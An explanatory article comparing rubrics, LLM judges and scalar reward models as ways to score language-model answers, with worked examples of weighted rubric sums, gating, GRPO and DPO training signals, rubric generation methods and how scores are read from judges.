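# How rubrics, LLM judges and reward models differ as evaluation standards and training signals

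## What a rubric, a judge and a reward model each contribute to a score

Developers use rubrics, LLM judges and reward models to score what a large language model (LLM) writes. An LLM is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Developers need scores to find out how good a model is and to train it to be better. Some tasks are easy to score. A sum, for example, has one right answer, and a program can compare the model's answer with it. Translations, essays and medical advice can be good in many forms, so scoring them requires another way to decide what counts as good.

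A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with a weight for each. A rubric made up entirely of yes/no questions is usually called a checklist. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score or compare answers. A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It learns to do this from many examples in which people, or other models, preferred one answer to another.

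Rubrics, judges and reward models contribute different things to a score. A rubric produces a score only when a person or model applies it to an answer, and a judge needs some standard of quality to apply. Researchers often compare the three as rivals, and some of those comparisons are informative. A small example shows what each contributes.

### One translation, four pairs of scores

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) shows the scores that several methods gave to two answers to a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One answer is a correct translation. The other starts with a few Spanish words and then turns into scraps of English, Chinese characters and stray punctuation.

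| Scorer | Correct translation | Garbled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Judge without a checklist | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Program check | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Judge with a checklist | 95.2 | 0.0 |

The checklist had two items of equal weight. Is the text in Spanish? Is it an accurate and complete translation of the English sentence?

The second and fourth rows are the most interesting to compare because they use the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In both, it scored the response from 0 to 100 under nearly identical instructions, and the researchers averaged 25 samples of its score. The question differed between the rows. Without the checklist, the judge rated how well the response addressed the instruction, and its average of 100.0 means that it gave the garbled answer full marks in practically every sample. With the checklist,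 it judged whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, and the score fell to zero.

The program check failed for a different reason. Viswanathan and colleagues had a language model write small programs to check criteria that code can test exactly. One sample program in their instructions returns "yes" if a text contains even a single Arabic character. A similar test for Spanish would pass the garbled answer, because it contains some Spanish.

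The table is weak evidence for much more than this, because the researchers chose the example, one of three, to illustrate their argument. In another example, about how dyspraxia affects command at a fire, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to a sound answer and 0 to a garbled one, so it can sometimes detect gibberish. The judge is also a 2024 model, much less capable than those available at the end of 2026.

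The scales are also not comparable. The judge's instructions describe what an answer must be like to earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, but the reward model's scale has no such descriptions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula developers commonly use to fit reward models, only the difference between two answers' scores has meaning. The reward model's score of 25.5 is therefore not a quarter of full marks, and the table doesn't show that the judge rated the correct translation four times as highly as the reward model did.

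Gaps between scores from the same scorer can still be compared. In the remaining example, the task is to write a sentence with the word "dense", and both answers are acceptable sentences about a forest. The reward model scored them 33.1 and 8.0, a gap of 25.1, which is almost as wide as its gap between a correct translation and gibberish. The judge with a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that reward models are too sensitive to wording. Three hand-picked prompts cannot establish that in general, but they do show a practical problem. The reward model gives no reason for its preference, so a developer cannot tell whether the 25.1 points reflect a real difference in quality or a quirk of the model.

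### Four questions to ask of any scorer

The rows of the table differ in where the standard is stated, who or what applies it, how quality is represented, and what people can read and change.

A standard is whatever determines what counts as a better or worse answer. Most of the checklist's standard is written down, as two questions and the weight given to each. The same Qwen model had drafted them, so a written standard need not come from a human. The reward model's standard is entirely in the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted. The judge without a checklist falls between the two, because its instructions included general criteria, such as directness and a fitting tone, but its standard for an accurate translation came from its own network weights.

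Applying a standard is a separate job. The judge applied the checklist in the translation case, but a person or a different model could have done so. If two judges are given the same checklist, any disagreement between them must come from how they read and apply it. A reward model can't be tested this way because its standard exists only in the network that applies it, so replacing the network also replaces the standard.

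The third question is what the scorer returns. A reward model returns one number. A judge may return a number or a verdict such as "the first answer is better", with or without a written explanation. A judge working through a checklist returns a score for each criterion, and these are then combined into a total, a step called aggregation. Viswanathan and colleagues average the program's score with the judge's wherever a criterion has a program, then take a weighted average over the criteria. In the translation case, suppose the program covered only the question about Spanish and the checklist held only the two listed items. The garbled answer then gets 50 on the first item (100 from the program, 0 from the judge), 0 on the second, and 25 overall, while the correct translation gets between 95 and 98. The correct translation still ranks higher, but the garbled answer's 25 points all come from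 the faulty program, as anyone who looks at the item scores can see.

A developer who wants Mexican rather than European Spanish can add a line to a checklist or edit a judge's instructions. A reward model has no such text to edit, so the developer would usually collect new comparisons in which the Mexican version wins and then train the network again. Even when people can read the standard, however, the scorer may not follow it. The scoring instructions that Viswanathan and colleagues print call for a 0 when a response contains a critical error. The judge without a checklist used a near-copy of those instructions and still gave gibberish a score of 100.

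*The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey of the field by Liu, Jin and colleagues from Renmin University of China, describes a rubric as what to judge by, an LLM judge as who does the judging, and a reward model as a way to output a score directly. This seems exactly right for rubrics and judges, and it explains why they combine easily. The description of reward models is a little too brief, because a network must learn some standard before it can output a score "directly". Liu and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the reward model's notion of quality as implicit in its parameters.

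The word "rubric" is also used in different ways. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require a rubric to have explicit, separate criteria, each of which an evaluator can check independently. They note that in education a single overall grading scale also counts as a "holistic" rubric, but they treat it as a forerunner of rubrics in their sense. In the educational sense, the judge without a checklist also had a rubric, and Viswanathan and colleagues describe its instructions as one. The narrower meaning, a list of separate criteria, is more useful here because it distinguishes the second and fourth rows of the table.

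### Measuring a model and training one

The model whose answers are scored is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and feedback. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model's action is the answer it writes. A score used only for measurement goes into a report or ranking and leaves the policy unchanged. In training, an algorithm uses the score to adjust the policy so that its future answers score higher. The number the algorithm is designed to increase is called the reward.

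Rubrics and judges were both used for evaluation before they were used for training. Gunjal and colleagues note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that benchmarks had already adopted rubrics written for individual prompts when their paper used such rubrics as rewards. One such benchmark is HealthBench, for which physicians wrote criteria for judging medical conversations. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that after judges proved effective for comparing chatbots, many developers began using them in place of reward models to produce training data. By contrast, developers built reward models for language models to train policies, and benchmarks for testing the reward models themselves came later.

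When a program can check the answer, training doesn't need a rubric, a judge or a reward model. The program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, and the policy receives a reward if the check succeeds. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often shortened to RLVR. According to Liu and colleagues, it works well on tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The translation example suggests why other tasks are more difficult, since a program can verify that a text contains Spanish but that isn't enough to verify the translation.

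There are two common ways to use scores to improve a policy on open-ended tasks. One is to turn them into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these pairs to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the point of comparison. DPO doesn't need to run a separate reward model during training.

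Viswanathan and colleagues took this route. They sampled two answers to each prompt from the policy, using a setting that makes word choices unusually random, which probably explains the gibberish. They scored both answers, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion, and labelled the higher-scoring answer as chosen. For the reward models, they did the same but kept the pairs with the widest gap in reward.

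Once the pairs are labelled, the scores are no longer used. For the translation, the reward model and the judge with a checklist produce the same preference pair, even though one gave 25.5 and the other 95.2. The judge without a checklist produces a tie, which gives DPO nothing to learn from. The scores matter earlier, when researchers decide which pairs to keep. The reward model scores the two sentences about the forest 25.1 apart, so researchers using its scores would probably keep the pair, and the policy would then learn to prefer one acceptable sentence over another. The checklist scores are less than a point apart, so researchers using those would be more likely to discard it.

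The other route is reinforcement learning proper, in which the policy keeps writing new answers during training and the scorer keeps scoring them. A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward. The algorithm then works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, typically in units of the group's standard deviation:

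advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the two translations were a whole group. The judge with a checklist gives rewards of 95.2 and 0.0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 47.6, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The reward model's 25.5 and 0.0 also give +1 and −1. The judge without a checklist gives two equal rewards, so both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Real groups are larger, and in them the spacing of the rewards also affects the advantages, so a scorer that puts one answer far above the rest pushes the policy differently from one that spreads the answers evenly.

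A score therefore has to meet different requirements in reporting and in training. In a report, its absolute value must be meaningful. If a judge gives gibberish 100, the report will overstate the quality of a bad model, whereas in training, if all the answers to a prompt tie at 100, the model just learns nothing from that prompt. For training, better answers must score higher than worse ones, so a number such as 25.5 can work even if it is useless as a grade. If a scorer wrongly favours long answers, a reported ranking will be somewhat misleading, but a model trained on those scores will learn to write longer answers.

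A scoring method that measures quality well may therefore still be poor for training, and there is some evidence of this. The specialised reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested were on the whole better than checklist scores at predicting which answer people preferred, but generally less useful for training the policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of LLM judges, found that letting judges give finer-grained ratings often improved training without consistently making their judgements more accurate. This may be partly because a finer scale produces fewer ties. The study recommends assessing judges both on how well they judge and on how much they improve the systems they guide, which seems sensible for reward models too.

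### Two senses of "reward model"

The term "reward model" causes confusion because it has two senses. In the broad sense, it covers anything that supplies a reward, including an LLM judge. Lambert uses this sense when he titles a section "Generative Reward Modeling (a.k.a. LLM-as-a-judge)". In the narrow sense, a reward model is a trained network that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Liu and colleagues use both senses within a few pages. Their discussion of "reward modeling" includes trained networks, automatic checks and LLM judges, but their comparison of rubrics with "reward models" concerns only trained networks.

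The difference can change what a claim means. In the broad sense, a judge that scores answers against a checklist is itself a reward model once its scores are used for training, so the title *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* would contradict itself. The title makes sense because the reward models it refers to, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, are reward models in the narrow sense. From here on, "reward model" has the narrow meaning, with "scalar" added where the meaning could be unclear. A language model trained to write an assessment and then give a score or a choice is always called a "generative reward model".

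## Written rubrics: criteria, weights and the total

Formally, a rubric is a set of pairs, each containing a criterion and its weight. Liu and colleagues write the set as {(d₁, w₁), …, (dₖ, wₖ)}, where d is the text of a criterion and w is a number for how much that criterion matters. The checklist for the Spanish translation was a rubric with two equally weighted criteria.

A rubric score depends on which person or model applies the rubric. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models apply the same expert-written rubrics to research reports from three AI systems. OpenAI's system earned 62% of the available marks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% from Gemini 3 Flash. The judges ranked the three systems in the same order but agreed on only 78.5% of the individual verdicts. Anyone who quotes a rubric score should therefore name the judge.

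### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Teachers used rubrics long before AI researchers did. In education, a rubric is a marking guide that sets out which aspects of a piece of work to assess and what weaker and stronger work looks like. Markers give one overall grade with a holistic rubric, but grade aspects such as argument, evidence and style separately with an analytic one. Holistic marking is faster but less informative, as Aich, Qi and colleagues note in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026).

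Chen and colleagues add an atomic form, the yes/no checklist. For example, "Does the answer say to call an ambulance?" belongs in an atomic rubric, and "How clear is the advice, from 1 to 5?" in an analytic one. Nearly all the rubrics discussed below are atomic.

The evidence that yes/no questions are easier to judge than graded ones is weak. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations, it matched the reference label 87% of the time on the single yes/no criterion and between 38% and 58% of the time on four graded ones. However, a judge with only two options is more likely to be right by chance, and on the graded scales Gemini was within one step of the reference at least 85% of the time.

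How finely to divide a rubric depends partly on the judge's reliability. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce published AI research, has rubrics with hundreds of items, and expert graders needed tens of hours to work through one. The paper points out that smaller items require less judgment, so a more reliable judge can use a coarser rubric.

Rubrics also differ in how many prompts they serve. A generic rubric applies to every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested one with four criteria, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. A prompt-specific rubric applies to only one prompt. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, one criterion in the same paper requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The judge only has to look for that dose in the answer, whereas with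 the generic rubric it would have to work out the right dose itself. Policies trained on the generic rubric did worse than those trained on prompt-specific rubrics.

### The weighted sum

The usual way to get from criteria to a score is a normalised weighted sum:

score = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than one with seven.

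*Rubrics as Rewards* uses a language model to label each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall, and gives these labels hand-chosen weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall is a likely mistake, and an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding it. To see how the weights add up, suppose a user writes that their father fell and hit his head an hour ago and has vomited twice since. The question and criteria are invented, but the weights are the paper's.

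| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency medical care now | Essential | 1.0 |
| Names further danger signs, such as confusion or a seizure | Important | 0.7 |
| Suggests noting the time of the fall for the doctors | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin for the headache | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that misses only the danger signs gets 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. An answer that misses only the emergency care gets 1.9/2.9 = 0.66, which is not much lower, although the father could die because of that omission.

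The one-sentence reply "Take him to the emergency department now" meets the essential criterion and avoids recommending aspirin, so it gets 1.9/2.9 = 0.66, the same score as a thorough reply that never mentions emergency care. Even an empty reply gets 0.9/2.9 = 0.31, because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

With negative weights, an empty reply no longer earns credit for avoiding mistakes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts marks for mistakes and divides by the total of the positive weights only. If "recommends aspirin" has a weight of −0.9, the empty reply gets 0 and the two replies that tied at 0.66 now tie at 1.0/2.0 = 0.5. This scale is better for a report, but it doesn't change training with GRPO, because every new score equals (2.9 × the old score − 0.9)/2.0 and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels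 such rescaling. Clipping can affect training, though. Rao and Callison-Burch raise negative scores to zero, so a reply that only recommends aspirin would score the same as an empty one.

### When other criteria make up for a failure

In a weighted sum, credit on some criteria can make up for failure on another. This compensation is often reasonable, since a slightly wordy answer with excellent content should still do well. It is much less reasonable for emergency care. The instructions for writing medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* say that a response missing an essential item is "invalid", yet such a response can still get two thirds of the marks.

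A larger weight is only a partial solution. To guarantee that an answer with the essential item beats one without it, the item's weight must exceed the sum of the other weights, which is 1.9 in the example. At most one criterion in a rubric can meet that condition.

Aich and colleagues measure compensation with failure score retention, the largest share of the marks that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. With emergency care as the only core criterion, the head-injury rubric has a retention of 0.66. Across 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks, the average was 0.95. This is partly because each criterion in a long rubric carries little weight. An answer that misses one of twenty equally weighted criteria, for example, loses only 5% of the marks. Retention is also a worst-case measure, because it is calculated from the core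 criterion with the smallest weight.

The same study found that in 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, the weights tended to give more marks to criteria that GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five experts, considered less essential. This is a disagreement between human experts and a model, and the model may be wrong.

Weights can also shift without anyone choosing to change them. If a rubric has three overlapping items about danger signs, each weighted 0.7, danger signs are effectively worth 2.1. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, analyse this for a judge that compares two answers by their weighted sums. They show that

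probability of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−½ · (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

where w is the list of weights, μ is how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and Σ records how noisy the criteria are and how far their errors go together. Take two equally informative criteria with equal weights and a correlation of ρ between their errors. The fraction in the exponent is then 2/(1 + ρ) times what it would be for one criterion alone. If the errors are unrelated, the second criterion doubles it. If the second is a copy of the first, ρ is 1 and nothing improves, although the topic now takes up twice as much of the score. Shen and colleagues therefore estimate the correlations from unlabelled answers and choose weights that discount the overlap. Their bound assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average, which is a lot to assume of criteria written by a model.

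A gate is a more direct remedy for compensation. It sets the whole score to zero if the reply fails a chosen criterion. With a gate on emergency care, the thorough reply that omits it gets 0, while the one-sentence reply still gets 0.66. A prerequisite is milder because it withholds credit only on the criteria that depend on the failed one. If danger signs and the time of the fall count only when the reply also recommends emergency care, the thorough reply drops to 0.31.

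Gates also have drawbacks. One mistaken verdict by the judge can reduce an excellent answer's score to zero. And if all of a weak policy's answers to a prompt fail the gate, their rewards tie and GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. This may be better than rewarding the least bad answer in a uniformly bad group. Liu and colleagues describe one training method that deliberately discards such groups, and others in which failing a single criterion cancels the reward.

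### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The weighted sum is a form of explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a fixed formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer and the whole rubric, including its labels, and returns one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* tried both. For implicit aggregation, it prompted the judge to consider the criteria "holistically" and give a rating from 1 to 10.

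Implicit aggregation needs no hand-picked numbers, and a sensible judge could decide that missing emergency care ruins an answer whatever else it contains. But the judge may also let other strengths make up for a failure when the rubric's writer didn't want that. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge comparing two answers to a coding request. The rubric required a complete, directly usable replacement for a function. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. With explicit aggregation, a developer could trace such a result to a weight and change that weight.

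The evidence is mixed on which approach is better. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest overall training results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which suggests that fixed weighted sums can be brittle. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of how accurately judges apply instruction-following criteria, found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time than the whole checklist together. These results are compatible, since accurate verdicts on each criterion can still be combined with a poor formula. Separate verdicts also require more calls to the judge. The policy in *Rubrics as Rewards* wrote 16 answers per prompt, and its rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so judging each criterion separately would take about 120 calls per prompt instead of 16.

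Whether the reward comes from a rubric or a reward model, the training algorithm usually receives one number. The common contrast between multi-dimensional rubrics and scalar reward models therefore holds only before the rubric's verdicts are aggregated. GRPO receives 0.66 for both the one-sentence reply and the thorough reply without emergency care, so it can't tell them apart. The separate verdicts still help a developer see what went wrong. Both sides of the contrast have exceptions. Liu and colleagues describe a method that trains on different rubrics in turn to avoid blending them. They also note that ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the checklist study, predicts scores for several dimensions before combining them.

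### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, roughly ten per conversation. Few developers can afford expert-written criteria for every training prompt, so language models write most training rubrics. Methods for generating these rubrics differ mainly in what information they give the model.

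The model that writes a rubric may see only the prompt, as in the checklist study, or also a reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* used reference answers to produce rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. A good reference answer gives the model facts that it might not know, but some reference answers contain very little. For a question about boric acid, the reference answer was one sentence saying that the acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene, and the model wrote seven criteria. One criterion is an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question.

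A third method starts from preference pairs. Developers give the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and it writes criteria that would separate them. They can then test the criteria on other pairs and keep only those that pick the better answer. Liu and colleagues point out that the most obvious difference between two answers may not be the most important one. If the better reply to the head-injury question happens to use bullet points, the model may write a criterion about bullet points.

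All these rubrics stay fixed while the policy changes. Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training, a method they call online elicitation. At each step, the current policy and a comparison model, such as an earlier version of the policy, answer the same prompt. Another language model looks at eight pairs of these answers, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It then removes duplicates and adds the remaining criteria, about eight, to the original ones before the policy's next update. This improved results on several benchmarks by up to 8% over training with the fixed rubrics alone.

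The paper also gives a mathematical reason to add criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. The error in the training update is at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a criterion lowers this limit if the criterion belongs on the complete list.

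An example from the paper shows why that condition matters. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks. One also says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is wrong because sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too. Rezaei and colleagues give this incorrect statement as a desirable feature that the rubric doesn't cover, but a new criterion for it would reward a mistake.

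### Common faults in rubrics

Aich and colleagues sort rubric faults into nine types in a taxonomy called RIFT. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies a version of it to medical benchmarks. The head-injury question easily illustrates five of the faults.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | "Gives sensible advice" |
| Non-atomic | "Recommends emergency care and names danger signs" |
| Ungrounded | "Follows current guidelines", without saying which |
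| Redundant | One item about danger signs and another about symptoms to watch for |
| Missing criteria | No item about emergency care |

To test whether these faults can be detected, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged the 60 expert-written rubrics and measured how 17 indicators of quality changed. A simple classifier used those changes to identify the type of damage correctly 75.0% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 56.7% of the time from reading the rubric. The comparison favours the classifier because it relied on the undamaged originals, which a developer checking a new rubric wouldn't have. More worryingly, Claude classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

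When the researchers merged several criteria into one, the average relevance of the criteria rose when it should have fallen, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. A developer who selected rubrics for high average relevance would therefore tend to get non-atomic ones.

### How good are generated rubrics?

Zhang and colleagues compared model-generated and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers. They took the pairs from existing benchmarks and kept difficult ones, including many in which the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. For each prompt, people wrote two to ten yes/no criteria without seeing the answers. Seven models then judged the pairs without a rubric, with the model-generated rubrics, and with the human-written ones. The table shows how often four of these models chose the answer that people preferred, as a percentage of pairs.

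| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Random guessing would score 50%, and some judges did worse because the researchers had selected misleading pairs. Generated rubrics helped every judge, but human rubrics helped far more. The gap between the two was about 27 percentage points for most judges and 22 for Gemini 3 Pro. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57% when it sampled up to 32 rubrics, but reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per prompt.

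The generated rubrics had many criteria, but often not the ones in the human rubrics. One generator, OpenRubric, produced about 15 criteria per prompt. These covered fewer than half of the human criteria, and 73% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations. That seems too harsh, because the human rubrics kept only items that had consensus, so they could easily omit a sensible criterion.

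Some of the errors are clearly serious, though. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The criteria in the generated rubric were about the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate.

The gap was measured on pairs chosen to be hard, and would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. But the comparison separates the standard from its application quite well, since the judge stays the same and only the rubric changes. Even with human rubrics, the best judge was wrong on about 15% of pairs, partly because it misapplied the rubrics.

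A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. A likely reason is that criteria such as "explains each step" don't help when both answers explain their steps and only one is correct. In *RubricBench*, by contrast, even a crude rubric could make the judge rely less on length and formatting.

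Accuracy rose to 66.8% when GPT-4o saw eight sample answers before writing the rubric. Shen and colleagues then refined the rubrics using recursive rubric decomposition. If more than two of the eight sample answers satisfy a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. The method discards duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a stronger model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20. The refined rubrics gave 70.0% accuracy with equal weights and 73.3% with weights that discount overlap.

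Some of this improvement comes from the sample answers rather than from better rubric design, because half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, the best result was 62.3%. On questions with correct answers, a model that has read a stronger model's solutions can put some of their content into the rubric, much as it can with a reference answer.

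Methods for generating rubrics are still improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) drafts five rubrics for each prompt and keeps the one that best separates strong models' answers from weak models' answers. It then looks for gaps by having a model write a response that satisfies every criterion and asking a separate reviewer what is still missing. Across the paper's benchmarks, which included a comparison with recursive decomposition, the resulting scores agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% more closely than those of the best competing generator.

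In training, generated rubrics have performed much closer to human ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained the same policy with different rubrics and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The policy scored 34.8% when trained with physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics generated from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics generated without those answers. The reference answers probably supplied much of the knowledge that the generated rubrics in *RubricBench* lacked.

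## Language models as judges

The standard that an LLM judge applies may be a rubric, a reference answer or a short instruction such as "rate how helpful this is". If the prompt gives no standard, the judge relies on what it learned in training. One general-purpose model can judge in all of these ways, although some developers train models specially for judging. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, write a judgement as a call to a model G. The call G(prompt(x, y)) returns an overall verdict on answer y to question x, while G(prompt(x, y, c)) returns only whether the answer meets criterion c. Both calls use the same model with different prompts.

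*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) traces the use of language models as judges to several papers from early 2023, including one on a method called G-Eval. Zheng and colleagues then popularised it with MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, by showing that strong judges often agreed with people's preferences. Those 2023 results are weak evidence about the judges of 2026. The people who labelled MT-Bench were unanimous on only 1,132 of the 1,814 comparisons that *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) took from the benchmark.

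### From a prompt to a verdict

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time. Lail's prompt, which comes from the benchmark RewardBench 2, is typical. It tells the judge to be impartial and to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. The judge must write a short explanation, then give a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The user's question and the answer to be scored come after these instructions.

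Suppose the judge is scoring the thorough reply to the head-injury question that never mentions emergency care. It might write that the reply describes the danger signs well but omits the most urgent step, and end with a 4. A program takes the last whole number as the score and ignores the explanation. If the text doesn't end with a number from 1 to 10, the program queries the judge again, up to three times.

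In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers and chooses the better one. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) told their judges to give the verdict as A or B inside double square brackets, so that a program could find it. A very small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, still gave no readable verdict on 16% of the reasoning questions when its prompt included a rubric.

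A pairwise judge doesn't have to decide what separates a 7 from an 8, but it needs many more calls than a pointwise judge to rank a large group of answers. For the 16 answers per prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards*, pointwise judging would take 16 calls, while judging every pair would take 120, or 240 if the judge saw each pair in both orders.

Whether it is more accurate to compare two answers directly or score them separately depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues tested several models on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of pairs when it chose between the answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was right on 79.3% with separate scores and at most 74.2% when it chose between the answers. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are old, but it makes sense that a weak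 model would struggle to keep track of two long answers at once.

Reference-based judging adds a good answer to the prompt, so the judge can compare answers with it instead of working out the solution alone. When Jayarao and colleagues used references written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on reasoning questions rose from 77.1% to 85.7%. The references didn't help the 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 64.0% to 57.1%. The method depends on the reference being right, and it works less well for open-ended questions, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

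### Reading a score from a judge

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and software then picks one. At the point where the score belongs, these probabilities form a distribution over the possible scores. Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.40 to a score of 7, 0.35 to 8 and 0.25 to 9. The most likely score, or mode, is 7, even though the judge puts 60% of the probability on something higher. The mean uses the whole distribution:

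mean = 0.40 × 7 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 = 7.85

Suppose the same judge assigns a second answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 for scores of 6, 7 and 8. The mode is again 7, so the two answers tie on that measure. The mean is 6.8, about one point below the first answer's mean. A policy could therefore learn from this pair only if the means were used as rewards.

Wang and colleagues found that the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across different judges, formats and tasks. When GPT-4o scored answers on a nine-point scale, the modes tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and comparing the means identified the better answer in 72% of those ties. A 99-point scale didn't reduce the ties, perhaps because the model mostly used a few of the available scores. *RubriX* (2026) notes that an earlier method, G-Eval, also uses the mean, weighting each possible score by its probability.

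Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, but a developer can ask for several scores and average them. In the first example above, the standard deviation is 0.79, so the average of eight scores would typically be within about 0.3 of the true mean. Lail tried this with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The judge put the correct answer first 71.7% of the time with a single score per answer and 81.5% of the time with the average of eight. Averaging cost about five times as much and reduced the number of ties from 353 to 77. Lail counts every tie as an error, so much of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties. Eight scores from the far cheaper GPT-5.4 nano gave 71.4% accuracy for 0.4 times the cost of one score from GPT-5.4.

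Averaging a judge's scores reduces random variation but not bias. If a judge overrates long answers, the average of its eight scores will overrate them too. The spread of the eight scores is also a poor predictor of mistakes, since Lail found a correlation of only −0.13 between the spread and whether the verdict was correct.

Asking a judge to write an explanation before scoring can make its score distribution less informative. Once the judge has written that a reply is "clear but incomplete", the score mostly follows from those words. In Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, asking GPT-4o for a brief explanation first reduced the standard deviation of its pointwise scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%. When the researchers used mean scores, judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

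### Changing the judge

If the prompt is only "rate how helpful this is", the judge's training determines how much accuracy counts compared with friendliness or length. Liu and colleagues describe the criteria as implicit in the model. Replacing the judge therefore also replaces most of the standard, much as replacing a reward model does.

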